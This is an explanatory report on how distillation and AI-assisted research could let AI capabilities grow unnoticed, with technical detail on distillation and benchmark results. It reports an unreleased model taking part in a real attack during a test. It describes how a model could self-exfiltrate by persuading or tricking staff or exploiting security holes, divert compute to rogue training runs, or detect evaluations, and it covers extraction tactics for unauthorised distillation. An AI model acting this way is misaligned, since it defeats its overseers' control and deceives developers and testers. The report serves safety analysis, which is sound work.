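# How distillation and AI-assisted research could raise an AI system's capabilities unnoticed

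## What is the worry, step by step?

AI companies routinely use distillation and AI-assisted research to make their models more capable. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In AI-assisted research, AI systems do part of the scientific and engineering work that goes into new models. The worry is that these methods could also make a system more capable without the people responsible for it noticing, either because they have lost control of it or because it improves faster than they test it.

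### Models, weights and compute

A product such as ChatGPT runs on a model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The weights are numbers stored in files, so anyone with a copy, enough chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model. This is why arguments about control are so often about who has the weights.

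Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual measure of a training project's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

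Post-training follows pre-training and needs less compute. The developer may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human needs to judge it. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer on each question, rather than from larger models alone. That shift probably makes growth in capabilities harder to see. A frontier pre-training run uses a huge number of chips for weeks, so few people at the company could miss it, while a round of post-training is much less noticeable.

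Developers also give models tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser, and let them act over many steps. A model working this way is called an agent.

### The two routes, and what oversight means

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. The student may learn from the teacher's final answers, its judgements, or its reasoning traces, which are the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. Distillation can be very cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on reasoning outputs from another of its models, R1, not counting V3's pre-training. Bengio and colleagues also cite researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. In unauthorised distillation, people with access to a closed model collect its answers and train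 on them against the owner's terms. Because distillation needs a teacher that already exists, it spreads capability but cannot by itself improve on the best model.

AI-assisted research can raise an AI system's capabilities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI R&D automation broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up the work of improving AI. It divides that work roughly between research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and make sense of surprising results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI has so far helped mostly with the engineering. One workshop participant, an employee of a frontier company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice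 environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. AI is also taking over some of the supervision of training. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

The two routes overlap. A model that writes or grades the training material for its successor is doing AI research, and if the successor trains on those outputs, the first model is also acting as a teacher.

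Oversight means understanding what an AI system or research process is doing, and being able to direct or stop it. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test for the ability to stop a model. He argued that owners control a model as long as they can shut it off, limit who uses it, move it between machines or delete it. His rule of thumb was to ask whether it runs on their own servers. A developer can pass that test and still lack oversight, because it may be able to delete a model without having an accurate idea of what the model can do. Automation particularly threatens this understanding. Toner and colleagues expect that heavily automated research would produce less material that people can read, and leave them less time to read it, while competition pushes companies to move fast.

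### Three different cases

Discussions of "AI improving in secret" tend to run together three situations with different culprits and different remedies.

**An AI system acts without permission.** Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured an unreleased model's hacking ability on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The test turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named played a key role, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. So OpenAI could still switch the model off, and the attack itself was not a gain in capability. To become more capable, a system would have to go further, for instance by starting an unapproved training run. It might do this on the developer's own machines, as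 part of a rogue deployment (AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people in charge), or on outside servers after copying its weights there.

**People hold a model and ignore the original developer's safeguards.** They may have stolen it or downloaded it. Leike remarked that open models are "already exfiltrated with their release". Suppose a group takes an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and fine-tunes it on answers collected from a stronger commercial model whose owner forbids this. People choose the goal and pay for the chips, and the AI does nothing on its own initiative. The original developer cannot ban their accounts or read their logs. Companies already treat the distillation part as a problem. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions stronger protections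 against unauthorised distillation.

**An authorised model improves faster than its developer tests it.** This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own policy requires further safeguards, and run tests to find out when a model has reached one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after new test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. It had placed earlier models one level lower, at "High". OpenAI's tests picked this up before release, but a similar jump could be missed if it came between two rounds of testing or in a skill for which nobody has written a test. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a missed jump could already be affecting the development of the next model.

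### The argument as five claims

The worry rests on five claims. Each could be true or false more or less independently of the others.

1. **Distillation transfers capability quickly and cheaply.** A student takes on a good part of its teacher's skill from a modest number of outputs, at a small fraction of what the skill cost to develop. The claim fails if students mostly pick up the teacher's style, or do well only on tasks close to their training examples.

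2. **AI systems can do much of the research that improves models.** "Much" needs pinning down. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose a yardstick: AI agents have automated most of a company's research and engineering once doing without them would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

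3. **The gains feed further gains.** A better model does more or better research, which yields a better model. For this feedback loop to speed up, each round must not become harder faster than the researchers, human and artificial, become more productive. Scarce chips could also stall it, since new ideas need experiments. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who takes the loop seriously, told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that limited compute was the strongest objection to it.

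4. **A system outside oversight could use these routes.** That means a system whose training, use or abilities those responsible for it do not know of or cannot control. It would need chips, data and money or accounts, as well as the skill to use them, and it would have to keep all of these long enough for training to pay off.

5. **Existing tests and rules would notice late.** Developers and governments test at particular moments, often just before release, while capability can grow in between. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no mechanism for following the ones that companies used internally. The tests themselves may also mislead, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

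The three cases lean on these claims unequally.

| Claim | AI acting without permission | People ignoring the safeguards | Authorised model outgrowing its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheap distillation | Needed, unless claim 2 holds | Needed, unless claim 2 holds | Can contribute |
| 2. AI does much of the research | Needed, unless claim 1 holds | Needed, unless claim 1 holds | Carries most of the weight |
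| 3. Gains feed gains | Only for runaway growth | Only for runaway growth | Only for runaway growth |
| 4. Usable outside oversight | Needed in full | Needed, but people supply the resources | Not needed |
| 5. Late notice | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Claim 2 matters most for the authorised model because new research can produce abilities that no earlier model had, whereas a developer that distils one of its own models has usually had the chance to test the teacher. People who ignore safeguards start behind the frontier, so catching up would be a large gain for them, and distillation may be all they need to do it.

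None of the cases strictly requires the feedback loop, although it gets most of the public attention. One round of distillation could take a model past a capability threshold. The loop affects how far and how fast the growth could go, and therefore how serious the consequences of discovering it late would be.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Irving John Good set out the oldest part of the argument, the loop, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". (Writers date the paper anywhere from 1964 to 1966; Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's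 *Good 1964*, traces it to talks in 1962 and 1963 and a final version of May 1964.) He opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. His argument contains claims 2 and 3 in an extreme form, but it doesn't cover distillation or growth that goes unnoticed.

A 2023 post by Leike added self-exfiltration to the worry, in which a model copies its own weights to a server its owner does not control. He thought the model might persuade an employee to copy them, trick one into doing so, or exploit a security hole in the systems that run it. He judged that an escape would probably be irreversible, since copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

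But Leike doubted that an escaped model could easily improve itself. It would need many chips and world-class machine-learning skill to compete with the leading developers. If it had that skill, its original owner could use the same model for the same purpose, with more resources. The model could possibly fine-tune itself to be smarter, but Leike thought it unclear how it would do this, and said it would face the unsolved problem of making its improved version share its goals. He expected an escaped model to become outdated and lose influence relative to newer ones, perhaps settling into a niche, quite possibly a criminal one, that paid its cloud bills.

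OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, warned of a system that improves itself and so becomes more capable of further improvements, in a burst that could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer). The following year, an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help.

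*Bare Minimum Mitigations* grew out of a two-day workshop of 20 participants on what that red line would require in practice, and it comes closest to the full argument. Clymer and colleagues describe agents inside a company that divert compute from approved experiments to their own training runs or research. They also describe governments that fail to recognise dangerous capabilities because they can't see that automated research has sped up. They disagree with Leike about escaped models, which they compare to time bombs that might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. Some of this disagreement arises because Leike asked whether an escaped model could keep up with the frontier, while Clymer and colleagues ask whether it could ever reach a catastrophic level, which it might do while remaining far behind.

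Clymer and colleagues suggest two mechanisms for rapid growth. In one, agents improve the algorithms behind AI systems and so become better at improving algorithms. In the other, a model generates training data, learns from it, and then generates better data. This second loop is close to distillation, with successive versions of one model as teacher and student. They call both mechanisms "speculative hypotheses" and say that rapid, low-cost improvement through software alone may never happen. Their threshold for concern also allows more compute than the phrase "little compute" suggests. It covers agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skill and up to 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training.

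Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on disagreed widely about how likely such an explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not settle the dispute, because people who start from different assumptions about how AI research works can fit the same data to their own view. In June 2026, Business Standard wrote in *Recursive self-improvement explained* that no AI system could yet design and build its successor without significant human involvement. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, it is the company's first public model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

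## How does distillation move a skill from one model to another?

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks the next token according to those probabilities. Every form of distillation adjusts the student's weights using something the teacher produced. Some forms need much more of the teacher's output than others, which largely determines who can use them. A company that distils its own model can read every probability, while someone who distils a closed model against its owner's wishes usually sees only text.

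### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a faster alternative to ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks. Ensembles are accurate but often too slow to serve to large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could learn much of what an ensemble had learned, and Hinton and his co-authors generalised the technique.

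Their starting point was that a network's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of a carrot. A label that just reads "BMW" contains none of this. Often the informative probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues added a "temperature" T to the softmax, where z is a token's score:

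$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one flattens them. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to 1 afterwards. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, usually has two parts:

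$$L = -(1-\lambda)\,\log q(y)\;-\;\lambda\,T^2\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log q_T(a)$$

p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and y for the correct answer. The subscript T marks probabilities at the raised temperature. The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, the second compares the student with the teacher, and λ sets the balance between them. A higher temperature weakens the second term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so that term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

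Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a single number that made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. So a student that sees the teacher's full probabilities can learn about a subject that was left out of its own examples.

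### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "After dinner she made a cup of", and only three tokens can come next. The teacher gives each token a probability p, and the student gives it a probability q. The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The forward KL divergence adds up p ln(p/q) over the three tokens, weighting by the teacher's probabilities, and the reverse adds up q ln(q/p), weighting by the student's. Both are measured in nats because they use natural logarithms.

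| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| cocoa | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 | 0.092 |

In ordinary training, the student learns from a text instead of a teacher. If the next word in the text is "tea", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Part of this loss comes from uncertainty that no training should remove, since a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still have a loss of 0.357 whenever the word was "tea". The larger loss therefore doesn't mean that the student has eight times as much to learn from the single word.

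The teacher's full distribution tells the student more than a single correct word does. In this example, the student gives tea, coffee and cocoa probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At temperature 1, both training methods push each token's score by its target probability minus the student's current one. Training on the word "tea" alone pushes the three scores by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, as if coffee and cocoa were wrong. Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes them by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and the push stops when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student learns from this one position that tea is likely, that the other two are acceptable, and that coffee is twice as likely as cocoa. With a real vocabulary, it gets tens of thousands of such targets at every position.

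With this method, the student's trainer needs access to the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary, and the two models normally have to share that vocabulary.

### Copying the teacher's text

Someone who can only read the teacher's answers can treat them as ordinary training text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this approach, known as sequence-level distillation, to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. The teacher writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the student trains to predict it token by token:

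$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The notation y with the subscript <t means everything written before token t. This is the ordinary loss from the example, except that the teacher wrote the text, and the only access to the teacher it requires is a user account.

A student can learn the same thing from sampled text, but with more noise. If the teacher completed the sentence about dinner many times, it would write "tea" in about 70% of cases, "coffee" in 20% and "cocoa" in 10%. Averaged over those samples, the push on the student's scores is again +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. But a student rarely sees many continuations of the same passage, so it needs more examples overall to average out the noise.

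Text also takes far less space to store than the full probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculated that the probabilities take up about 129 kilobytes per token, or some 260 petabytes for C4, the public collection of web text they used for training. Keeping only the 128 largest of roughly 32,000 probabilities made their students noticeably worse, by 0.11 nats. But the gap shrank to within 0.01 nats when they combined the shortened list with ordinary training on the real text, weighted at 30%. An owner who reveals only the largest probabilities therefore probably still gives away most of the value of the full set.

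Distillation on reasoning traces uses the same loss, but the training text contains the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. The student therefore gets a target at each step of the solution, whereas with the answer alone it would have to find those steps itself. DeepSeek's reported cheap gains came from this kind of distillation. The method needs access to the traces, which is why owners guard them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an association of AI developers, describes traces as a prime target and notes that companies typically hide the full versions from users. People try to get them by writing prompts that make the model explain its reasoning on difficult science problems, or by giving it a draft chain of reasoning and asking for corrections.

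### Letting the student write and the teacher score

A student model trained only on its teacher's text is prone to errors in long answers, because it has learned to continue the teacher's text but in use must continue its own. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it has to work from a position that no training example covered. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning research, which shows that if a learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's examples, its total error over T steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to εT². Doubling the length of the task could therefore quadruple the total error.

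On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text that it will train on. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing its next action, and "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the current student. For each prompt, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens, and each token gets a reward:

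$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training loss is then −Σ rₜ log q(yₜ | x, y<ₜ), with the rewards held fixed during the update. A positive reward makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the example, the reward would be +0.336 for "tea", −0.405 for "coffee" and −0.693 for "cocoa". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the average reward is −0.092, which is the reverse divergence in the table with its sign changed. This is why papers describe the method as minimising reverse KL. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this version, which scores only the tokens that the student wrote, as the most common. Other versions compare the whole vocabulary, or a short list of likely tokens, at each position.

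The direction of the KL divergence affects how the student answers. Forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to any text that is likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability widely. Reverse KL penalises it for writing text that is unlikely under the teacher. According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related method, this makes the student settle on one good way of answering. The better choice depends on the goal. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student, forward KL gave a lower loss on held-out text (2.42) than reverse KL (2.70). But their students trained on existing text, and their test rewarded covering every plausible continuation, which matters less to someone who wants a correct answer. On-policy training can also use forward KL, as *Stable On-Policy Distillation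 through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) does.

Song and Zheng point out that when the teacher scores the student's own tokens, a negative reward discourages a bad token without indicating what should replace it. If the teacher would have used a step that the student almost never writes, training barely pushes the student towards that step. Some variants therefore add the teacher's top candidates as extra targets. The teacher's scores can also be wrong, because it is scoring text that it would not have written. In one mathematics study that Song and Zheng cite, the teacher became less accurate as it continued from longer stretches of the student's work.

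On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can return probabilities for text the student has generated. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of post-training software, the teacher can run on a separate server and have a different architecture, but it must divide text into the same tokens as the student. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families. Developers are also starting to use the method earlier in training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from its training data for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. There is no external check on whether the result is right.

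### Using the teacher as a judge

A teacher can also grade whole answers. The student writes one or more answers to a prompt, the teacher returns a score R for each, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student to raise the average score:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The teacher's scores are text, so an ordinary account is enough to collect them. A score contains much less information than a list of probabilities, since it reduces an answer of perhaps a thousand tokens to one number. The trainer can get more information by asking the teacher for its reasons. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a technique of unauthorised distillation, in which people prompt a strong model to explain its full grading method, including its criteria and how it finds errors, and train on the explanation.

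*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to build a judge from text alone. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves, so the student's answers must resemble the teacher's more closely to earn the same reward. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families as students. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes on-policy distillation more awkward for an outsider but doesn't rule it out.

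### What the scaling law shows

For some time, it was unclear whether distillation was worth the trouble compared with ordinary training. Several developers had reported that using it in pre-training produced better models, but at least one study had reported worse ones. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a large controlled comparison to find out. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, varying the size and training of both teacher and student. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, at temperature 1, with no ordinary training added. The researchers measured performance by cross-entropy, the average ordinary loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

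From 697 distillation runs they fitted a formula for the student's loss:

$$L_S = L_T + G \cdot H$$

$$H = \left(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$$G = L_T^{-c_0}\left[1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. The term with the tilde is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters, except G and H, are constants fitted to the data. H shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, with diminishing returns. G depends on the teacher's loss, both on its own and relative to the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training data because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. It fitted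 the observed losses to within about 1%.

To compare the methods at equal compute, Busbridge and colleagues counted three costs. If F(N) is the number of operations that a model with N parameters needs to process one token, the total is roughly

$$3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

for training the student, running the teacher on the student's tokens, and training the teacher. Distillation came out ahead only if two conditions held. The teacher's training had to be free, because the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's budget had to stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the teacher's only purpose was to produce one student, ordinary training was the better use of the compute. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up, since distillation changes how a network learns but not what a network of that size can represent.

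Unauthorised distillation meets the first condition because somebody else has paid to train the teacher. People outside the large companies, or a system acting without permission, may also have too little compute to reach the threshold. The law is only indirect evidence about these cases, because Busbridge and colleagues did not test distillation from sampled answers. They expected their findings to carry over but said they could not be sure. Their training data was also a poor source of reasoning skill, and most of their models scored close to chance on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge.

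### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher produces a better student only up to a point, beyond which improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. For a student with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula with its published constants predicts a loss of about 2.37 from ordinary training. With a teacher whose loss is 2.3, the student's loss would be 2.36. It would fall to 2.28 with a teacher at 2.0 and to 2.25 with one at 1.7, but rise to 2.29 with one at 1.5. The last two results are extrapolations, because those teachers would be better than any in the study.

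Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified mathematical model. In it, the right answer is a sum of many components, of which the teacher can represent the first m and the student the first n. Each has a limited total strength to distribute among its components. While m is smaller than n, adding components to the teacher helps the student or at least does no harm. Once m exceeds n, the teacher puts some of its strength into components the student cannot represent, leaving less for the ones the student can. The student copies these weakened components and gets worse. In an experiment with small networks, a student also got worse when its teacher stayed the same size but trained on more data, so the gap depends on how much the teacher has learned as well as on its size.

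This qualifies the first claim behind the worry, that distillation transfers capability quickly and cheaply. A small model cannot learn everything a frontier model can do just by training on its outputs. But this limit isn't fixed, because a student with more training can make use of a stronger teacher, and someone with several teachers can pick one that suits the student.

### When a student can pass its teacher

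A student usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher at the distilled skill. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so it learns the teacher's mistakes and adds its own wherever it fails to match the teacher. Every factor in the scaling law's second term is positive, so the student's predicted loss is always higher than the teacher's.

The experiments included exceptions in which some students larger than their teachers outperformed them. The advantage disappeared with further distillation, as the student came to match the teacher everywhere, including in its errors. Busbridge and colleagues could not explain why these students had initially done better. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020), summarising earlier work, also notes that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can equal or beat it.

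Distilling several teachers into one student is a more dependable way to produce a student that outperforms any one of them. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks and distilled their averaged predictions into a single network. This student classified 60.8% of short slices of audio correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way and 61.1% for all ten together. Developers now do something similar with language models, distilling specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields into one general student. That student may be more capable overall than any of the specialist models, even if it does no better than each one in its own field.

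Students can also exceed their teachers when part of their training signal comes from another source. Hinton and colleagues found that adding the correct labels improved their students, because a student that cannot match its teacher exactly does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer. A modern equivalent combines the teacher's token scores with a reward for answers that a program has verified. In one such study in Song and Zheng's survey, students the same size as their teacher exceeded its reported scores, while a student of a different size scored below them. A developer who wants a model to train a better successor needs a source of correction outside the model, such as correct labels or verified answers.

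## How much does a student model gain, and what else does it pick up?

In 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitations of ChatGPT.

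"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes training GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion, to imitate ChatGPT. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than the original models, and some scores fell as the training data grew. The students picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the crowd workers missed the mistakes.

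Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. A student trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Starting from a larger model also helped far more than adding conversations to the training data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take either an impractical amount of its output or a better starting model.

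### Students that trained on reasoning traces

By 2025, developers could start from better models and train them on reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, includes an experiment with six students, all open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the same 800,000 samples from R1, with two or three passes through the data and no reinforcement learning.

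In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried using far less data. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 difficult, varied and cleanly formatted examples. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

The table compares 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, with R1 in the last row. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard problems for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at PhD level. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

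| Model | Teacher's examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own chat version | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek's version with reinforcement learning only | None | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think for longer | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled student | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
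| R1 (671 billion parameters) | Not applicable | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The large differences here are hard to dismiss, but small ones mean little because the two teams ran their tests differently and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek's student closed about 86% of the gap between Qwen's chat version and R1 on AIME, and about 58% on GPQA, which depends more on knowing science.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the same unevenness more clearly. It scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning traces. DeepSeek described this as beating the best closed models, but outside mathematics the results were mixed. The student had a higher rating than GPT-4o on Codeforces, a programming contest site (954 to 759), but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, another programming test (16.9% to 32.9%), and on GPQA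 (33.8% to 49.9%).

The student's base model mattered as well as its size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly lower on AIME (70.0%) than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but higher on GPQA (65.2%).

### Why the newer students did better

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Even at 8,000 tokens each, s1's 1,000 examples would total 8 million tokens, well within the range that Gudibande and colleagues had tried two years earlier. But s1 started from a much stronger model, and its examples contained worked reasoning on hard problems instead of chat. Its developers also tested it on the kind of problem it had trained on, which makes it similar to the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023.

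An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. It seems unlikely that 1,000 examples, many of them wrong, taught the student much new mathematics. More likely, it already had most of the mathematics from its earlier training and learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps. A further experiment fits this explanation. When the student was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems, without further training.

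The choice of examples mattered. When the researchers picked 1,000 at random, only for length or only for variety, AIME performance was around 30% worse on average. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on their chosen 1,000. Somebody copying this method would therefore need either good judgement about which questions to use or the budget to collect many more answers.

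These experiments leave some doubt about how much of the gain came from the teacher, because a student that writes longer answers also uses more compute per question. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) points out that published results for reasoning models rarely separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of model size and of the compute used for training and answering.

 

A newer experiment suggests that the teacher sometimes adds little. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open model on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced Chinese model. The student improved markedly, but a version trained on its own outputs reached the same score. All three work for CTGT, a company that markets its own finance models, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, the student already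 had some of the skill that it seemed to gain from the teacher.

The 2023 doubts about broad imitation mostly stand. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science and programming, and high scores there don't show that a student has acquired its teacher's knowledge of other subjects. Narrow gains may still be enough to make unnoticed growth a concern, since a dangerous skill such as hacking is itself fairly narrow.

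### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A developer without a teacher model can try to produce the same skill by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 training steps. The model wrote 512 answers at each step, or over 5 million in all. It then scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled student, which started from the same base model, scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

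Reinforcement learning seems to work better on large models, which makes distillation especially useful to anyone with little compute. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the company got substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters and above. In another run, however, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Qwen's own chat version of that model.

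DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve its distilled students, but left that work to others. It also thought that going beyond the best existing abilities might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### How much the hidden reasoning is worth

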